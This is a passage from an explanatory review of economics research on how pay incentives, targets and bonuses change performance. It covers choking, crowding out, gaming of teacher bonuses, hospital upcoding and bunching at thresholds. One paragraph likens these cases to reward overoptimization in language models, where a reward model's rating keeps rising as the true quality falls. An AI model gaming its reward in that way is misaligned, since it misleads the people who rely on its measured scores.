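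| Experiment | Levels of pay per unit | Output as pay per unit rose | Quality as pay per unit rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, flat-wage workers | 2 (none, bonus above target) | Up 31% | Defect rate up by a third |
| Hong and colleagues, piece-rate workers | 2 (usual rate, usual rate plus bonus) | Up 3% | No detectable change |
| Heywood and colleagues | 2 (none, 1.2 yuan with fines) | Up 8% to 12% | Worse with loose monitoring, better with close monitoring |
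| Shi | 2 (none, piece rate) | Up | No decline |
| Guiteras and Jack | 5 (5 to 25 kwacha) | Up 5% to 7% over the range | About 10% more errors over the range |

Only the Malawi experiment, with five pay levels, could in principle show the shape of the response to pay as well as its direction, but the response was so small that the data show little about its shape. Guiteras and Jack fitted quadratic equations, which allow the response to bend, and got similar results with straight lines. Their separate estimates for each combination of pay, minimum rate and monitoring were too noisy to identify the shape. A straight line, a curve that levels off and a very shallow hump would probably all fit about equally well.

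Another limit is that Guiteras and Jack tested pay only up to 25 kwacha per unit, although they estimate that an employer could profitably pay up to 40, ignoring the costs of hiring and monitoring. They would therefore have missed any sharp fall in quality between 25 and 40 kwacha.

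## Choking and crowding out as other reasons for an inverted U

In the Malawi experiment, the highest piece rate was five times the lowest, which may not be enough to reveal a downturn. In an experiment in rural India, the highest reward was a hundred times the lowest, and the people who could earn the most did worst. They played simple games of skill and memory, one person at a time, so they had little opportunity to game the score. Psychologists call it choking under pressure when people do worse because they want so badly to do well.

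Very small payments can also backfire by displacing a reason someone already had for doing a job, which economists call crowding out. Because of these two effects, a fall in performance as incentives rise doesn't by itself show that anyone gamed a measure.

### Very large rewards for simple games

Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues report the Indian experiment in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2005). They recruited 87 residents of a rural town, who had 5.6 years of schooling on average. Each person played six games, such as fitting nine metal quarter-circles into a frame, repeating a sequence of flashing lights, and steering a ball through a tilting maze. The researchers randomly assigned each player to a group that earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees for a "very good" result in a game, and half as much for a "good" one. People in rural India spent an average of 495 rupees a month at the time, so a player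 in the top group who did very well in all six games would have earned nearly five months' spending.

In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, players got a "very good" result in 25.6% of games when offered 4 rupees, 22.2% when offered 40 and 6.3% when offered 400. The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable, but the drop at 400 rupees is statistically significant. The curve is flat and then falls, with no rising part. Ariely and colleagues suggest that even 4 rupees may have been enough to get people's best effort, but they had no unpaid group for comparison.

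The cutoff for a "very good" result makes the fall in performance look steeper than it was. In the game with flashing lights, the average score dropped from 6.5 lights in the 4-rupee group to 5.2 in the 400-rupee group. The share of players who reached the cutoff of eight lights dropped much further, from 32.1% to 3.5%.

Ariely and colleagues write that higher incentives worsened performance in eight of the nine tasks across their three experiments. That count is generous, because in a game of throwing balls at a target, the 400-rupee group earned 22.4% of the possible money and the 4-rupee group 17.9%. The abstract of the journal version, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009), makes the more careful claim that very high rewards hurt performance "with some important exceptions".

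There was one exception in a second experiment, with 24 students at MIT. Each student did two four-minute tasks for up to $30 per task, and again for up to $300 per task. With more money at stake, the students got faster at alternately pressing two keys, which takes only effort, but worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10, which also takes thought.

In the third experiment, 39 students in Chicago solved anagrams for 33 cents each, sometimes privately and sometimes in front of the group. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three in private and 0.67 in public. Pay per anagram was the same in both cases, so people can choke even when incentive strength doesn't change.

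Psychologists have several explanations for choking. People may start to think about movements they normally make automatically, like a golfer who becomes conscious of the swing. They may focus too narrowly to have an unusual idea, or thoughts of the money may distract them. The Yerkes–Dodson law, an older generalization from animal experiments in 1908, holds that performance is best at a medium level of arousal. That would produce a full inverted U, but the Indian data show at most its right-hand side.

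### Higher stakes without choking

A later and much larger experiment found no choking. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi questions that people tend to get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Other questions involved the chance of having a disease after a positive test, which cards to turn over to check a rule, and estimates made after seeing an irrelevant number.

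A correct answer could earn 130 shillings (about $1.30) in some sessions and 13,000 in others. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income. Students offered it spent 39% longer on each question, and their share of correct answers on bat-and-ball questions rose by about 10 percentage points from 38%. Enke and colleagues found no significant change on the other five types of question. Across all the questions with a simple right or wrong answer, the share correct rose by 3.7 points with a standard error of about 2, which makes an overall decline unlikely.

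Some of these questions were so hard that performance could not have fallen much. With the smaller bonus, for example, students got only 11% of the harder disease-type questions right. But they got 59% right on an easier version of the card task, and that figure didn't fall with the larger bonus either.

The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. The Nairobi students had more time than they needed, whereas the Indian players had a time limit or a fixed number of tries. The Indian players could also win nearly five months' worth of their spending, compared with 1.3 months' worth in Nairobi. Choking may require a task that people can spoil by being tense, such as steering a ball, but nobody varied these features one at a time.

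### Payments too small to help

The idea of crowding out goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci in 1971. Students played with a puzzle in three sessions, and some were paid to solve it in the second. In the third session, when nobody was paid, the students who had been paid earlier spent less time on the puzzle than the others. Deci concluded that the money had weakened their own interest in it.

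Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, tested what happens while the payment is still on offer. They gave 160 students in Haifa 50 questions from a test resembling an IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels for coming, and four groups of 40 earned a further 0, 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer, where 0.1 shekels was about three US cents. The groups averaged 28.4, 23.1, 34.7 and 34.1 correct answers, respectively. The group offered 0.1 shekels did worst, and tripling the payment from 1 shekel to 3 made no real difference.

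Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern among pairs of teenagers who collected money for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs offered a reward worth 1% of their collection brought in 154, and those offered 10% brought in 219.

The recovery in the IQ test is well established, but the initial drop is not. If a small payment had no effect, a drop as large as the one in each experiment would still occur by chance about 9% or 10% of the time. The drop also came largely from people who hardly tried. Eight of the 40 students offered 0.1 shekels got nothing right, compared with four of the 40 unpaid students. Among the teenagers, nine of the 30 pairs offered a 1% reward came back with nothing, compared with three of the 30 unpaid pairs.

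People who set pay may not expect this. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students 1 shekel for each correct answer a test taker gave, and let them give the test taker 0.1 shekels of it as an incentive. Forty-six chose to do so. Based on the averages above, this would have cut their own earnings from 28.4 shekels to about 20.8.

The journal version, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), describes the effect of pay as "not monotonic", meaning that performance doesn't move in only one direction as pay rises. An inverted U is also not monotonic, but here performance falls at first and then rises.

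The Nairobi students showed no such dip. Their share of correct answers was 3.4 percentage points higher with the 130-shilling bonus than with none. But this is weak evidence against crowding out, because the unpaid questions always came first and 130 shillings may not have seemed insultingly small.

### Payment as bad news about a job

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain crowding out by what a worker learns from an offer. Suppose an employer knows how unpleasant a job is and the worker has only a rough idea. The worker takes it on if

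θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ

Here θ is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the worker without any pay, b is the bonus for success, and ĉ is the worker's estimate of how unpleasant the job will be.

An employer who knows the job is unpleasant worries that the worker suspects it too, and so offers a bigger bonus. A worker who understands this will take a big bonus as a sign that the job is unpleasant. Raising b therefore increases the left side of the inequality but also raises ĉ on the right. A large bonus can also suggest that the employer expects the worker to struggle, if the employer knows more about the worker's ability than the worker does.

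This theory doesn't by itself predict the drop at low pay. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, workers always put in more effort for the larger of two bonuses that employers actually offer, as long as the bonus lasts. If they put in less, employers would save money by offering the smaller one. Effort suffers after the bonus ends, because workers still think less of the job. That fits Deci's puzzle players better than it fits the IQ test.

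Effort can drop when someone offers a bonus that a well-informed employer would avoid. In an invented example, success is certain and worth 10 to a volunteer, who values the effort required at 8 and so does the job unpaid. Any offer of money raises that estimate to 12. With a bonus of 1, the volunteer would gain 11 for effort valued at 12, and so refuses. A bonus of 3 makes the job worthwhile again. A sensible employer would offer either nothing or at least 2, but researchers who assign pay at random may well offer 1.

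Gneezy and Rustichini prefer a looser explanation, in which any mention of pay turns a favor into a transaction and people then judge whether the price is fair. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe the mention of pay as a signal about the purpose of the activity. Either account can explain a sudden drop when payment begins, followed by a recovery. The idea that a large bonus makes people doubt their ability has less support. Enke and colleagues asked students how confident they were in their answers and found no decline in confidence at the higher stakes.

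Bénabou and Tirole's model also implies that data from ordinary workplaces can mislead. If employers offer the largest bonuses where they expect the least effort, larger bonuses will accompany worse performance even if each bonus helps. A downward slope across firms could therefore appear without gaming, choking or any current harm from the pay.

The rule "pay enough or don't pay at all" is in some tension with another common rule, "pay, but not too much". Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, call this tension a remaining puzzle and suggest that crowding out is more likely among people who are already highly motivated. The two rules could also apply to different ranges of pay. Performance might then fall when payment starts, recover as pay grows, and fall again when the stakes become frightening, a pattern that a single inverted U could not describe.

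### Telling the causes apart

Choking and crowding out differ from gaming most clearly in how they affect the measured score. The table applies to experiments in which researchers assign pay at random and measure the true outcome separately.

| Cause | Measured score as pay rises | True outcome as pay rises | Gap between them | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choking | Flat or rising, then falls | Falls with the score | Little change | Reduce the tension but keep the pay |
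| Crowding out | Falls when small payments begin, then recovers | Follows the score | Little change | Compare no pay with very low pay |
| Gaming | Rises | Rises more slowly, or falls | Widens | Look for acts that raise only the score |

A study that records only the score can't detect gaming, because honest improvement also raises the score. Recording only the outcome doesn't distinguish gaming from choking. Suppose the outcome at two firms goes from 10 to 12 to 9 as they raise their bonuses. If the score at the first firm also goes from 10 to 12 to 9, choking is a plausible explanation. If the score at the second goes from 10 to 15 to 20, the workers there are probably gaming it.

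Someone who looks only at the outcome can also mistake gaming for crowding out. In the earlier example of a teacher who drops reasoning to concentrate on basic skills, the outcome fell and then recovered as the bonus grew. But the teacher's test results rose throughout, whereas crowding out would have lowered them at first.

These effects may occur together in real workplaces. Someone too nervous to work well may start cheating to reach a target, and the score could then hold steady while the outcome falls. The gap between them would still widen, so measuring both is more informative than looking at the shape of either curve alone.

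Overoptimization in language models follows the pattern of gaming, since the reward model's rating keeps rising while the gold rating falls. For best-of-n, the rise in the reward model's rating is nearly automatic, because the highest-rated of 100 answers will on average score at least as well as the highest-rated of 10. Choking therefore can't explain the fall in the gold rating.

An inverted U in an organization is comparable to reward overoptimization only if the score keeps rising after the outcome has peaked. The Indian games don't meet this condition, because the score itself fell. The Chinese factories come closer, since output rose along with the defect rate, but the number of units without defects probably rose too.

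## Teacher bonuses and hospital payments checked against independent measures

Schools are a good place to look for a widening gap because pupils can take a second exam that doesn't affect their teachers' bonuses. Better teaching should raise marks on both exams, while coaching for the rewarded exam should raise marks only on that exam. The second exam is also only a proxy for what pupils know, and it may cover different topics, but it has much the same role as the gold rating in the reward-model experiments.

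Researchers express score changes as numbers of standard deviations (SD) so they can compare exams with different marking scales. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 struggling primary schools in western Kenya. A Dutch charity ran a two-year prize program in 50 of them, chosen at random. Teachers won prizes if their school had the best or most improved results in the district's government exams. The prizes, such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, and 24 of the 50 schools could win one.

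The charity didn't want teachers to push weak pupils out before the exam, so its formula counted every pupil in the upper grades who was enrolled at the start. A pupil who missed the exam was given 15 marks out of 100 in each of six subjects and zero in English, less than guessing would usually earn.

In the second year, schools in the program scored 0.22 SD higher on this formula than the comparison schools. Pupils who took the government exam did 0.14 SD better. On a separate exam that the charity set, which didn't affect the prizes, they did effectively the same (0.02 SD worse).

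Most of the gain on the formula came from getting pupils into the exam room. If a share p of pupils take the exam and their average mark is T, the school's average is pT + (1 − p) × 12.9, where 12.9 is the average mark for an absent pupil across the seven subjects. With σ as the standard deviation of marks, small changes in p and T therefore change the formula by

[(T − 12.9)Δp + pΔT] / σ

Here T was 38, σ was 12.2 and p was 0.59. The program raised p by 0.07 and T by 1.66 marks, so extra exam attendance added 0.144 SD and better marks added 0.080 SD. The rule that protected weak pupils also gave teachers an easy way to raise the score, because an extra pupil with an average mark was worth 25 marks to the school even if the pupil had learned nothing new. Some of the extra pupils may have benefited from taking the exam, but the dropout rate didn't change.

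Glewwe and colleagues found about a fifth of teachers absent during unannounced visits. The prizes had no detectable effect on absence or on how much homework teachers set, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. Pupils in the program improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, possibly because they had learned not to leave answers empty, although this comparison used only four multiple-choice questions.

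The evidence on behavior fits gaming, but the evidence from the two exams is less clear. The difference between the gains on the two exams is not statistically significant. In the first year, when both exams were multiple-choice, pupils gained about 0.05 SD on each. In the second year, the charity switched its exam mostly to fill-in-the-blank questions, and the results diverged. Glewwe and colleagues think teachers had by then learned how to win prizes, which is plausible, but the new format could have produced some of the gap by itself. The charity's second-year exam also covered only English and math, while the largest gains on the government exams were in geography, history and religion. Pupils may have learned some history that the charity's exam did not test.

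### Gains in unrewarded subjects in India

A larger trial in India had a better result. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh to individual teacher bonuses, school-wide bonuses, or no bonuses. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in their pupils' average math and language marks, after a 5-point threshold in the first year. Each point was worth about 6% of a month's salary, and the average bonus was about 3% of annual pay.

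After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 SD ahead in math and 0.17 SD ahead in language. They were also 0.11 SD ahead in science and 0.18 SD ahead in social studies, which did not count toward teachers' bonuses. The science gain is evidence that teachers did not take time from science to drill arithmetic.

Pupils may have done better in science and social studies because they could read better. Their marks in these subjects were mostly close to what Muralidharan and Sundararaman predicted from their math and language marks. In the second year, science marks were 0.05 SD below the prediction. This is weak evidence that teachers took a little time from science, but the gains in reading and math more than made up for it.

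Scores in unrewarded subjects can show whether teachers neglected other work but not whether the math gains were real, so the researchers also compared types of question within the rewarded exams. In the second year, the bonus raised marks by 4.3 percentage points on questions that had appeared in earlier tests and by 3.9 points on new ones. It helped about equally with routine questions and with unfamiliar ones that tested the same skill. The exception was language in the second year, where pupils gained 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and only 2.7 on the rest. Teachers probably did some coaching in exam technique, but it can't account for most of the improvement.

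In multitask theory's terms, the tasks seem to have been complements, at least in what pupils learned. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also point out that effort in Indian schools was usually low. An earlier survey had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching, so teachers could do more of one task without doing less of another. The bonus didn't improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more.

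Kenyan teachers also had plenty of room to work harder, so low effort alone can't explain why the two trials differ. One difference is that the Indian score was harder to game. Outside teams ran the exams, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally, and a pupil missing the exam affected the bonus much less than in Kenya. The exams used as checks also differed, so the gaps in Kenya and India don't measure quite the same thing.

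Glewwe and colleagues suggest that weak group incentives may encourage low-effort ways to raise scores, while strong individual incentives may make better teaching worthwhile. If so, stronger incentives could narrow the gap between rewarded scores and independent measures, the opposite of what we would expect from overoptimization. But Kenyan winners received prizes worth 2% to 4% of annual pay, similar to the average Indian bonus, so reward size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

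The Indian trial varied incentive strength in one respect. Schools had three teachers on average, so a teacher who raised the marks of one class received only about a third as much under the group bonus as under the individual bonus. After two years, pupils were 0.15 SD ahead under the group bonus and 0.28 SD ahead under the individual one. If gains were proportional to b, the group gain would have been about 0.09 SD. The estimate is about one standard error above that, so the data fit a straight line and a flattening curve about equally well. A group bonus may also make teachers cooperate or watch each other, which is unrelated to b.

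### Incentive strength in Houston

Imberman and Lovenheim (2013), in *Incentive Strength and Teacher Productivity*, studied many levels of incentive strength within one bonus scheme. The school district in Houston, Texas, ranked high school departments (all the teachers of one subject in one grade at one school) by how much their pupils had improved. Teachers in the top half of departments earned a bonus, and those in the top quarter earned twice as much, up to $7,700 each in the later years of the scheme.

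A teacher with half of a department's pupils can do far more to win the bonus than a teacher with a twentieth of them. The share of pupils therefore stands in for b. But schools don't hand out pupils at random, and they may give more of them to their best teachers. Imberman and Lovenheim dealt with this by measuring how the relationship between a teacher's share and pupils' marks changed once the scheme began:

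mark = β₁ × share + β₂ × (share × scheme in force) + other factors

The other factors include pupils' earlier marks, their backgrounds, and anything that affected a whole school in a given year. β₁ measures any advantage that teachers with large shares already had, and β₂ measures the response to the incentive.

On the rewarded state math exam, β₂ was 0.24, so pupils gained 0.024 SD for every ten percentage points added to their teacher's share. On the unrewarded Stanford math test, they gained 0.003 SD. The gap between the two exams therefore grew by about 0.02 SD for every ten points. Few studies of organizations measure how such a gap changes with incentive strength.

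The slope is uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the estimates would differ by about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance. The same pupils took both exams, so the true precision may be better, but Imberman and Lovenheim don't report a test of the difference. They warn that the exams share only some topics, and the marks have a correlation of 0.63. Pupils had also spent less of the year with the teacher when they took the Stanford test in January than when they took the state exam in March or April. One alternative calculation, based on department sizes before the scheme, even gives an increase of 0.07 SD on the unrewarded exam for every ten points, though with a large margin of error.

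Imberman and Lovenheim also estimated the effect of a larger share at each level from zero to 50%, using teachers within 15 percentage points of that level. For teachers with almost no share, a ten-point increase raised marks on the rewarded exams by 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The effect shrank as the share grew and reached zero at a share between 20% and 30%. The abstract of the journal version, Imberman and Lovenheim (2015), reports the same pattern.

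The measured score rose with incentive strength and then leveled off, while Stanford test scores showed no significant change at any share. Taken at face value, the gap between the two widened and then stayed about the same, and neither fell. But only about 5% of teachers had a share above 40%, so Imberman and Lovenheim could easily have missed a fall at the top of the range.

The share is also an imperfect measure of b. A department far below the cutoff has little chance of a bonus, and a department far above it is nearly certain to get one, so a teacher with 30% of the pupils may have a strong incentive in one school and almost none in another. The effect of a bonus can also depend on how the school pays it. Imberman and Lovenheim describe an American experiment in which an ordinary bonus had no significant effect on marks, but marks improved when teachers received the money in advance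 and had to return it if their pupils did badly.

Randomized trials of teacher bonuses in New York and Nashville found no significant effect on marks. These trials provide little evidence about gaming, because there was no clear rise in marks to check. *Pay by Design*, an experiment on ways of turning pupils' results into teachers' rewards, notes that little evidence shows which designs work best in practice. Most trials compare a single scheme with no scheme.

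### Cheating when the stakes rise

Teachers can also raise marks by cheating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for this in Chicago's public schools, partly by searching for suspicious runs of questions that a whole class had answered correctly. They estimated that 4% to 5% of elementary school teachers helped their pupils cheat, according to Glewwe and colleagues, and cheating became more common after the city introduced high-stakes testing.

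That suggests the direction of the effect but doesn't tell us how much of the city's improvement was false. If, hypothetically, 5% of classes cheated and each gained 1 SD as a result, the citywide average would rise by only 0.05 SD. That is small compared with the gains in India, but as large as the average effect Imberman and Lovenheim calculate for some subjects in Houston.

In the first year of the Kenyan program, one school lost its chance of a prize because its teachers had colluded with exam monitors. Glewwe and colleagues excluded its marks for that year and found little sign of cheating elsewhere. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found two cases of cheating in the second year and dropped both from their analysis. Excluding such cases makes sense for estimating what pupils learned, but it removes the most blatant gaming from any estimate of the gap. With so few cases, the effect on the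 averages must be tiny.

A gap between rewarded and independent measures can arise without cheating. Glewwe and colleagues cite a Virginia study that found school districts put more calories in lunches on exam days. They also cite work by Daniel Koretz on a bonus scheme in Kentucky, where scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test but by much less on another test. That gap is far larger than in any of the three studies below, but the Kentucky scheme was not randomly assigned.

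| Study | Incentive | Rewarded score | Independent check | Gap | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glewwe and colleagues, Kenya, year 2 | Prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's pay | +0.14 SD | −0.02 SD | 0.15 SD | A sign, with doubts about the check |
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman, India, year 2 | Bonuses averaging 3% of annual pay | +0.22 SD | +0.15 SD in other subjects | 0.07 SD, if subjects are comparable | A sign, and a rough slope for the score |
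| Imberman and Lovenheim, Houston math | 10 points more of a department's pupils, for a bonus of up to $7,700 | +0.024 SD | +0.003 SD | 0.021 SD | A slope for the gap, and a rough curve for the score |

In Chicago, the weakest performers faced the most pressure, because the city held back pupils with low marks and put their schools on probation. Schools with very low marks in one year have often had some bad luck too, so they tend to improve the next year anyway. Improvement would therefore appear to rise with pressure even if the pressure had no effect. Random assignment removes this problem in Kenya and India. It is less of a concern in Houston because the incentive depended on a teacher's share of pupils, which had no obvious connection to a bad year.

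### Diagnosis codes in American hospitals

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays hospitals a fixed price per stay, set by the patient's diagnosis group. Many groups come in pairs, with a higher price for patients who have complications. The recorded severity of illness is the measured score, the patient's actual condition is the true outcome, and the price difference between the two groups in a pair is b. Upcoding means giving a patient a higher-priced code than their condition justifies.

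In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005), Leemore Dafny studied a 1988 reform that widened the price difference for some pairs of codes more than for others. Hospitals moved more patients into the higher-priced code where the difference grew most. If those patients had been sicker, they should have received more intensive treatment, but Dafny found no matching increase. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Silverman and Skinner, in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), found a similar shift toward the best-paid code among pneumonia patients, again strongest at for-profit hospitals.

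The reform changed many prices by different amounts, so it allows an estimate of how much recorded severity rose with the size of the price change. Treatment data check those records only indirectly. Some hospitals may have been careless about recording complications before doing so raised their payments, in which case part of the rise made the records more accurate. Having doctors reread the patient files would settle this better than treatment data can.

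Upcoding resembles the case in the workplace model where h is zero and gaming is useless but harmless. The insurer pays more and the patient gets the same care. The gap between payment and care can grow with the price difference until every patient who could plausibly have the higher code has it, but upcoding itself doesn't make patients' health decline.

### Waiting-time targets in England

In the early 2000s, the British government set maximum waiting times for hospital treatment in England. It published hospital ratings, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood, in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), call this system "targets and terror". Reported waits fell, but Bevan and Hood describe hospitals that tampered with their waiting lists or put off follow-up appointments, which the targets didn't cover, to see new patients in time. Bevan and Hood argue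 that nobody could be sure how much of the improvement was real, because auditors rarely checked the figures. They make a similar complaint about the four-hour target for treating emergency patients.

Propper and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not put the same pressure on its hospitals. Waiting times fell more in England. The researchers looked for signs that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or that patients left in worse health, and found neither.

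The two accounts are compatible, because some managers can falsify their lists while most hospitals treat people sooner. Waiting times are also unusually close to what patients want, since a shorter wait is itself a benefit. In Baker's terms, the angle between the score and the outcome is small, so even strong pressure to improve the score should mostly do good. The comparison could still miss harm from deferred follow-up appointments, because a patient who loses some eyesight while waiting for a check-up may not appear in any hospital's figures on deaths or discharges.

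England and Scotland provide two levels of pressure, enough to show the direction of its effect. Comparisons among hospitals within England are harder to interpret. Those with the longest waits needed to improve the most, but they were also the most likely to improve after an unusually bad year, as with the weakest schools in Chicago. Hospitals could also choose how to respond. One might hire surgeons and another might edit its waiting list, and a manager with no money for surgeons has more reason to edit the list.

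## Bunching at target thresholds

A hospital with a maximum waiting time to meet gains nothing by shortening a wait that is already within the limit or one that will exceed it anyway, so only patients near the limit affect its results. Exam pass marks and sales quotas work the same way, and researchers often find bunching around them, an excess of cases just on the rewarded side. Bunching can reveal gaming even when there is no second exam or hidden inspector to check the score against.

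### Counting the excess

Economists first used bunching to study taxes. Kleven's *Bunching* (2016) reviews the method and distinguishes two kinds of threshold. At a kink, the slope of the reward changes, as when a higher tax rate applies to income above a certain level. At a notch, the reward itself jumps, as when one more mark turns a fail into a pass.

To measure bunching at a pass mark, a researcher counts the pupils at each mark and leaves out the marks that someone might have changed. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the remaining counts and extends it across the gap to estimate how many pupils would have received each mark without a pass mark. Subtracting the curve from the real counts gives an excess on the passing side and a shortage, called the missing mass, on the failing side. If pupils only moved from one side to the other, the excess and the missing mass should be equal.

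In an invented example, the pass mark is 65. Outside the range from 60 to 65, the number of pupils rises by two per mark, with 98 at 59 and 112 at 66.

| Mark | Predicted by the curve | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 61 | 102 | 82 | −20 |
| 62 | 104 | 74 | −30 |
| 63 | 106 | 61 | −45 |
| 64 | 108 | 43 | −65 |
| 65 | 110 | 280 | +170 |

The curve predicts 520 pupils between 60 and 64, just below the pass mark. The actual number is 170 lower, and 170 more pupils than predicted received the pass mark, so about a third of the near misses became passes.

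This method detects only gaming that is concentrated at the threshold. If teachers added three marks to every paper, the whole distribution would shift and there would be no spike.

### Exam scores in New York

High school pupils in New York State take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. Pupils needed 65 in five core subjects for a standard diploma, and for some years 55 was enough for a lesser one. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school graded the exams. They had to regrade math and science papers that first scored between 60 and 64.

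*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) applied the bunching method to 1.6 million core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. It estimates that teachers inflated about 6% of all scores, and 44% of those close enough to a cutoff to be worth changing. Most of the inflated scores rose by only a few points. Even if each had risen by five, the average across all exams would have risen by 0.3 points, so the inflation distorted the pass rate much more than the average score.

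The pupils could not have aimed for exactly 65, because they did not have the charts that convert raw points into final scores. The spikes also match the size of the score increases graders could give. In math and science, where a grader could usually add one point at a time, almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one extra essay point typically raised the final score by four, and the excess extended a few points past the cutoff.

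In 2011, after newspapers reported the spikes, the state told schools to stop regrading near misses. In one year, the share of inflated scores near the 65 cutoff fell from 62–73% to 13–17%. In June 2012, some schools sent their papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools graded them. Inflation there fell to 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but stayed at about 12% in schools that still graded their own papers.

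Teachers' pay doesn't seem to explain the score inflation. In a randomized experiment that linked bonuses to Regents results, teachers inflated 41% of near-miss scores in the schools with bonuses and 44% in the schools without them. Inflation was also common before the city and federal governments began to judge schools by these exams. Dee and colleagues think teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. The stakes for pupils mattered, since the spike at 55 shrank as that score stopped counting toward a diploma.

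An inflated pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10. Pupils who failed usually studied the subject again and retook the exam, and some then did much better.

### False reports, shifted dates and real effort

In New York, the spike came from false reporting. People can also produce a spike by changing when something happens or by working harder to reach the target. A single period's figures may look the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence. False reports should disappear when an outsider does the measuring, as they did under central grading. Shifting the timing should leave a dip in the neighboring period. Suppose a sales team that normally closes 100 deals a month closes 130 in the month before a deadline. If it closes 70 the next month, it probably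 closed 30 deals early, but if it closes 100, the extra sales were probably real.

Discharges from American long-term-care hospitals are an example of shifted timing. Medicare pays these hospitals modest amounts early in a patient's stay and a large lump sum once the stay reaches a set number of days. Eliason, Grieco and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic Patient Discharge*, found that the hospitals discharge a disproportionate number of patients just after that point. The recorded lengths of stay are accurate. Whether the timing harms patients depends on when they were ready to leave.

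Salespeople have similar reasons to change when a deal closes. Steenburgh describes a 1998 study by Paul Oyer, who found that firms' reported revenue tends to rise in the last quarter of their fiscal year and dip in the first quarter of the next. Salespeople could be shifting the timing of deals, but they would produce much the same pattern by working hard until the deadline and then resting.

Prices can help distinguish these explanations. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a software company whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more, so closing several deals in one quarter could pay more than spreading them out. The data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014). For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later.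 Salespeople gave larger discounts when closing in the current quarter paid them more, which cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. Kwak, who used to work in the industry, notes that the scheme might still be worthwhile if it makes people work hard enough to cover that loss.

Managers can also game their own targets through their subordinates. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) uses data from 244 firms to estimate that sales managers' interest in meeting their own quotas explains 13% to 15% of quota changes and retentions among poor performers.

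But in Steenburgh's own study, lump-sum bonuses mostly made salespeople work harder, and there was little sign that they shifted the timing of sales. How a firm pays the bonus may also matter. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships received sales bonuses after meeting a target or in advance, with the money taken back if they missed it. Paying in advance seems to have hurt results, partly by increasing the incentive to game, though the estimates are imprecise. By contrast, the American teachers' pupils improved when the bonus came first.

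### Four hours in an English emergency department

England's four-hour target required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival (98% when it began in 2004). In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week owed about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined records of 24.7 million visits and found a very large spike in waits ending just before four hours. They fitted a curve to the waits outside the range of 180 to 400 minutes and used it to estimate that the target shortened waits within that range by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours.

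Staff could have created the spike by writing down false times. The researchers checked the last digit of the recorded waits, which should be spread evenly from 0 to 9, and concluded that less than 1% of records were likely to be false. A careful forger could evade this check by varying the digits, but false times alone would not explain why the target also led doctors to order more tests and admit more people to the wards.

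Some of those admissions look like gaming, because admitting a patient ends the measured wait. The target raised the admission rate among affected patients by 4.6 percentage points, with no detectable increase in the average number of procedures or days in hospital. The extra admissions, which Gruber and colleagues describe as placeholders, raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

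Although the spike included some gaming, the true outcome improved. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, as the published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), also reports. After a year the reduction was about 3%. Using an earlier version of the estimates, the Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated that the target prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

Faster care seems to explain the fall in deaths. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most dangerous conditions, and their death rate also fell most, although their admissions did not rise more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about the same amount.

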